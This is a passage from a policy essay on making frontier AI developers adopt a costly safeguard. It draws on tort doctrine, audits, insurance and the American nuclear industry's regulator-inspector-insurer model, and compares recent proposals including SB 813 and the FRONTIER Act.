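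The threat to stop car production was not believable, and the industry got its delay, but the deadline still changed what every manufacturer built. A regulator could also set deadlines for a safeguard that developers have not adopted, for instance by requiring them to test it within six months and use it within 18. For each deadline, the regulator would need a penalty it was willing to impose, such as a daily fine. Otherwise developers would expect the deadlines to slip, as the airbag deadlines did.

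Applying the requirement only to new models would be easier still, because nobody would lose a service they already had. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two weeks after the five shutdowns. In response, the NRC left most reactors running but issued no new operating licences for almost a year. Japan went further after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Its reactors had to stop for routine inspections about every 13 months, and the authorities would not let them restart without new safety checks. By May 2012 all of them were offline. Imported gas replaced much of the power, at great expense.

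Frontier developers release models so often that a rule applying only to new ones would soon cover most of what people use. If going without new models cost the public $50 million a day instead of $1 billion, a pause in releases could last 70 days before its cost exceeded the safeguard's net benefit for a year. Developers could try to avoid the rule by calling a new model an update or by using it internally without releasing it, so the rule would need to cover both. Older models would also remain without the safeguard until people stopped using them.

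A regulator could also set the same requirement for every developer but threaten to suspend only the last one to comply. Mark Kleiman, who studied crime policy, similarly recommended that police who can't punish everyone at once concentrate the threat on a few offenders and move on to others when those stop. No developer would want to be last, and the threat would be believable because the other four would still be serving customers. The threat would fail if all five held out together, though competition law would probably make such an agreement riskier for them than the suspension.

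## How each institution relies on the others' judgments

A regulator that can't punish every developer at once may still change what they all do, because courts, insurers and auditors act on its decisions. Each institution saves work by relying on the others' conclusions, so bad judgments spread as quickly as sound ones.

### How one judgment feeds another

Under a doctrine called negligence per se, showing that someone broke a safety law is sometimes enough to prove carelessness. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a car hit a buggy at night and killed its driver, who had no lights although New York law required them. Benjamin Cardozo held that driving without them was negligence in itself, so the jury could not excuse it as reasonable. The doctrine applies only if the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident and protect that kind of victim. The breach must also have caused the harm. Some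 states treat a breach only as evidence of negligence, and in California it creates a presumption that the defendant can rebut.

A plaintiff might try to use SB 53 this way against a developer that broke its own safety framework. The developer would reply that only the state's attorney general can collect the law's penalties. Even if the plaintiff won that argument, the doctrine would apply only to what the developer had promised, and no developer has promised the unadopted safeguard. But if an agency required the safeguard, a plaintiff would no longer have to prove that it was worth its cost.

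Complying with a regulation usually doesn't protect a defendant from a negligence suit, but federal law can block the suit. Alexis Geier was hurt when her 1987 Honda, which had seat belts but no airbag, hit a tree. She argued that Honda should have fitted an airbag. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled against her 5–4 because the Department of Transportation had deliberately let carmakers choose between several kinds of protection. In 2011 the court allowed a similar suit over a lap-only seat belt because giving carmakers a choice of belt type had not been an important aim of the department's rule. A frontier AI developer sued for omitting a safeguard would therefore benefit if a federal agency had considered that safeguard and deliberately left it optional.

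An audit has less legal force than a regulation, but a developer can show a clean report to a jury as evidence of care. Judges need not accept the auditor's criteria. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), an appeals court upheld the convictions of three accountants over a company's misleading accounts, although eight leading members of their profession had testified that the accounts met its standards. The court reasoned that the jury could consider whether the accounts gave a fair picture, whatever the profession allowed. This was a criminal case, but a judge in a negligence suit could treat AI standards the same way.

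Insurers have long relied on tests done by others. American fire insurers helped fund Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s to test electrical equipment. AI insurers also need outside tests because, as Allen explains, they can't see which models their customers run or whether those customers have the controls they claim. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* quotes the argument that mandatory audits would let insurers offer clearer cover. An audit could show that a control exists, but the insurer would still have to decide whether it was enough.

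Regulators also rely on outside judgments. Since 1996, federal law has required American agencies to use standards from private bodies where practical, instead of writing their own.

### When the judgments become circular

In 1971 the new American workplace safety agency adopted about 400 exposure limits from a 1968 list by a private association of industrial hygienists. Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem later found that the association had relied heavily on unpublished information from companies for about 100 substances. The limit for vinyl chloride was 500 parts per million until 1974, when the agency cut it to 1 after animal experiments and the deaths of workers showed that it was too high. Before the cut, an inspector who enforced the limit, an insurer that trusted the inspection and a court that treated compliance as evidence of care would all have been relying on the same number from the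 association.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose a standards committee writes down the precautions developers already take. An auditor finds that a developer meets the standard, and an insurer offers a lower premium because of the audit. After a catastrophe, the developer tells the court that it met the standard, passed the audit and had insurance, and the court finds that it took reasonable care. The committee then sees no reason to change the standard, and no one has asked whether the unadopted safeguard was worth $300 million a year.

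Agreement between the four institutions is stronger evidence that the safeguards are adequate if each institution examined them separately. If each had an independent 20% chance of missing a serious gap, all four would miss it 0.16% of the time. If three of them copied the first, all four would miss it 20% of the time. Adding a fifth institution that examined the safeguards itself, with the same independent chance of missing the gap, would reduce this to 4%.

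The circle breaks only if at least one institution applies a test that doesn't refer to existing practice. A court could use Hand's formula, the Federal Trade Commission could use its unfairness test, and the European Commission could ask whether a model still poses a serious systemic risk. The other institutions could then keep relying on that institution's judgment. If a regulator required a safeguard, for example, auditors would check for it, insurers would ask about it, and plaintiffs could rely on negligence per se.

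A test like Hand's formula isn't enough if all the facts come from the industry. A jury might apply it correctly and still reject a safeguard because every expert it heard had learned what was feasible by working for a developer.

### How American nuclear power combined the institutions

American nuclear power has combined a regulator, an industry inspectorate, a mutual insurer and a limit on liability for more than 40 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the plants. In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, the companies that ran the plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of replacement power. The Price-Anderson Act limits the companies' liability to everyone else.

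About every two years, a team from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that includes staff from other companies visits each nuclear plant and grades it from 1, the best, to 5. Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* describes how INPO's president showed the grades at a yearly meeting of the industry's chief executives, which embarrassed those with bad grades. The nuclear insurer NEIL also required INPO membership for cover and used the grades in setting premiums, so a bad grade could cost a company money.

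Rees concludes that the influence of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, depended partly on the threat of action by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter blaming the company's senior management, which helped to remove the chief executive and president soon afterwards.

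The industry's unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the 2000s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but NRC rules also became stricter, and competition in electricity markets gave companies another reason to keep their plants running.

Critics object to INPO's secrecy. The group Critical Mass sued the NRC for INPO's reports, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them confidential. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether INPO's standards are too low. Critics also say that the NRC has relied on INPO too much. In the 1980s Congress told the NRC to set training requirements for plant workers, and the NRC issued a policy statement that relied on INPO's accreditation programme. Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a court held that Congress had required binding rules.

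Having several inspectors didn't always help. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's lid, leaving only about a centimetre of steel lining to hold in the coolant. Neither INPO nor the NRC had recognised the danger. The NRC had relied on the company's false assurances about its own inspections of the lid.

Courts have mostly left the standard of care for nuclear plants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In a 1995 ruling on claims from Three Mile Island, a federal appeals court held that federal radiation limits defined the duty the plant's operators owed to the public. Other appeals courts have taken a similar view. Under this rule, a plaintiff can't win by arguing that the limits were too lax.

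Price-Anderson also limits the damages. Private insurance covers the first $500 million of an accident, and the owners of all the country's reactors then contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Japan's official estimate of the cost of the Fukushima disaster is about ten times as much, although it includes dismantling the plant. Critics call the limit a subsidy that weakens the incentive to take care. Defenders reply that victims get a large, reliable fund, and that each company has a reason to worry about the others' safety.

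Oxford Law Blogs describes a similar incentive in the proposal that AI developers pay each other's unpaid damages. It suggests they might form mutual insurers, as many large American law firms have, or agree to develop and share technology for aligning AI.

The nuclear industry also had a safeguard it hadn't adopted. In 2012, after Fukushima, the NRC's staff recommended filters for the emergency vents of 31 reactors, to trap radioactive material if operators had to release pressure. Several European countries already used such filters, but no operating American reactor had them. INPO compared plants with the best practice in the industry, so it had no American example to use. NEIL didn't insure the people and land outside the plants, which the filters would mostly protect, so it had little financial reason to ask for them.

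Only the NRC had a test that did not refer to existing practice. The NRC can require an improvement if the extra safety is substantial and justifies the cost. Its staff calculated that the filters' cost exceeded their measurable benefits, but argued that other benefits justified the cost. Companies argued that pumping water into the reactor building would work about as well. The commissioners required stronger vents but not filters, and in 2015 they dropped the idea of a filter rule. They may have been wrong, but they considered whether the whole industry should do more.

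### Proposals for AI

Most proposals to combine these institutions for AI would use private assessors licensed or approved by a government, often called independent verification organisations. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes requiring developers to buy the services of licensed private regulators. In April 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version, called private governance, with a safe harbour for developers that earn a certificate. Gabriel Weil would instead rely mainly on courts.

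| Proposal | Who sets the level of safety | Who can overrule the assessor | Protection in court | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | The government | The licensing agency | None needed, since taking part is compulsory | Academic proposal |
| Ball's private governance | Approved private bodies | The government, by withdrawing approval | Yes, when users misuse a model | Academic proposal, now also model legislation |
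| SB 813 (California) | Approved assessors, under state criteria | The state agency that approves them | No special protection | Signed in September 2026 |
| Connecticut pilot | Approved assessors | The state's consumer protection department | Some, but not immunity | Enacted in spring 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Congress, through a test of benefits against risks | A new Commerce Department official | None for developers | In Congress; sponsor has announced a revision |
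| Anthropic's June framework | Legislators and an agency | The agency, except under one option | None, according to Amodei's later outline | Proposal |
| Weil's liability plan | Courts, after harm | Not applicable | None | Academic proposal |

Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, the government would set the outcomes it wants and private regulators would work out how to achieve them. Developers could switch between regulators, which would compete on cost and efficiency. A regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes could lose its licence. This would suit self-driving cars, because an agency can count accidents. But a lax regulator of frontier AI could go decades without a catastrophe to expose it.

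Hadfield and Clark (who works at Anthropic) suggest a more practical approach to biological weapons. An expert group would license testers who can establish with high confidence that a model will withstand "state-of-the-art adversarial efforts" to get help from it. This could end the circular reliance because it compares a model with the best attacks rather than with other models' defences, so every developer would fail if those attacks worked on every model.

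Ball would protect certified developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model, unless the developer was reckless. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that he compares his plan to bank supervision, and that the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation. A safe harbour gives developers a reason to volunteer for certification, but it also keeps some cases away from courts that might find the whole industry careless.

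How much a safe harbour would improve safety depends on what the certificate requires. Suppose it gave complete immunity to a developer worth $1.5 trillion, and victims would otherwise always win. With a 0.1% yearly risk of a catastrophe, immunity would save the developer $1.5 billion a year in expected damages. If the certificate required the unadopted safeguard, the developer would spend the $300 million to get immunity. If not, the developer would be immune without the safeguard, and adopting it would no longer save $750 million a year in expected damages, which might otherwise have persuaded the developer to adopt it. For a developer with only $100 billion at stake, immunity would save $100 million a year, less than the safeguard costs, so it would not adopt the safeguard in either case.

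California considered a safe harbour for developers of certified AI models and then dropped it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by certified models. Another early version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), created a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. A plaintiff could have rebutted the presumption by showing that the certification requirements were too weak, whereas immunity would have ended the case.

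The official summary of the final law mentions neither protection. Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says it takes effect on 1 January. The state's Government Operations Agency has until the start of 2028 to set up a system for choosing and regulating assessors. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the assessors as "super-auditors" that could judge whether a model goes beyond minimum legal requirements. An assessor could therefore recommend the safeguard, but taking part is voluntary, so a developer could ignore the recommendation or never ask for an assessment. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed a bill creating a state registry of AI auditors.

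Connecticut's consumer protection department may approve up to five assessors. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not make it immune. LawAI adds that Virginia is studying the idea.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give assessors a stronger role. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that an outside auditor would check whether a large developer follows its own framework, while a licensed assessor would judge whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate. The bill requires the assessor to report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to say how it would respond to any recommended corrections. The bill sets fines for withholding access or reports, but none specifically for refusing a correction.

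The bill's test of adequacy doesn't refer to custom, but it is weak. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the earlier shutdown example, losing every frontier model would cost the public $1 billion a day. If five developers contribute equally, each one's models bring benefits of about $73 billion a year, against $2 billion of expected catastrophic harm. Every developer would pass easily without the safeguard. They would fail under Hand's formula, which compares the safeguard's cost with the harm it would prevent. Congress could fix this by requiring every precaution that prevents more expected harm than it costs.

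Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce could order a fresh assessment or revoke the licence of an assessor that had approved an inadequate model. The bill would largely stop victims of a catastrophe from suing a licensed assessor, except for wilful misconduct. Assessors might refuse the work or be unable to get insurance without this protection, but it leaves the Under Secretary as almost the only check on a lenient assessor. The July version of the bill doesn't give developers similar immunity, so a court could still find a developer negligent after an assessor had approved its safeguards.

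The FRONTIER Act went to House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One of its sponsors wanted a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). As of mid-September, none of that summer's AI bills had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). OpenAI supports the act (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). On 19 November, Lori Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service).

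A government backstop helps only if officials can use it when an assessor is too lenient. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders cover only imminent risks, so officials could not use them to require the safeguard that the developer had not adopted. Under Anthropic's "cabined discretion" option, an agency could not require it either if the developer and the assessor were both content without it.

LawAI objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own assessors under these schemes. It would prefer to require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money on their assessments. That would work better for common losses than for catastrophes, where insurers would have little at stake even under Trout's mandate.

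Weil's plan avoids relying on a lenient assessor, because no certificate would protect a developer from damages. A developer would have to consider a safeguard even if every auditor and insurer ignored it. But a court would judge only after an accident. Unless the law made developers strictly liable, the jury would probably still hear about the standards the developer had met and the audits it had passed.
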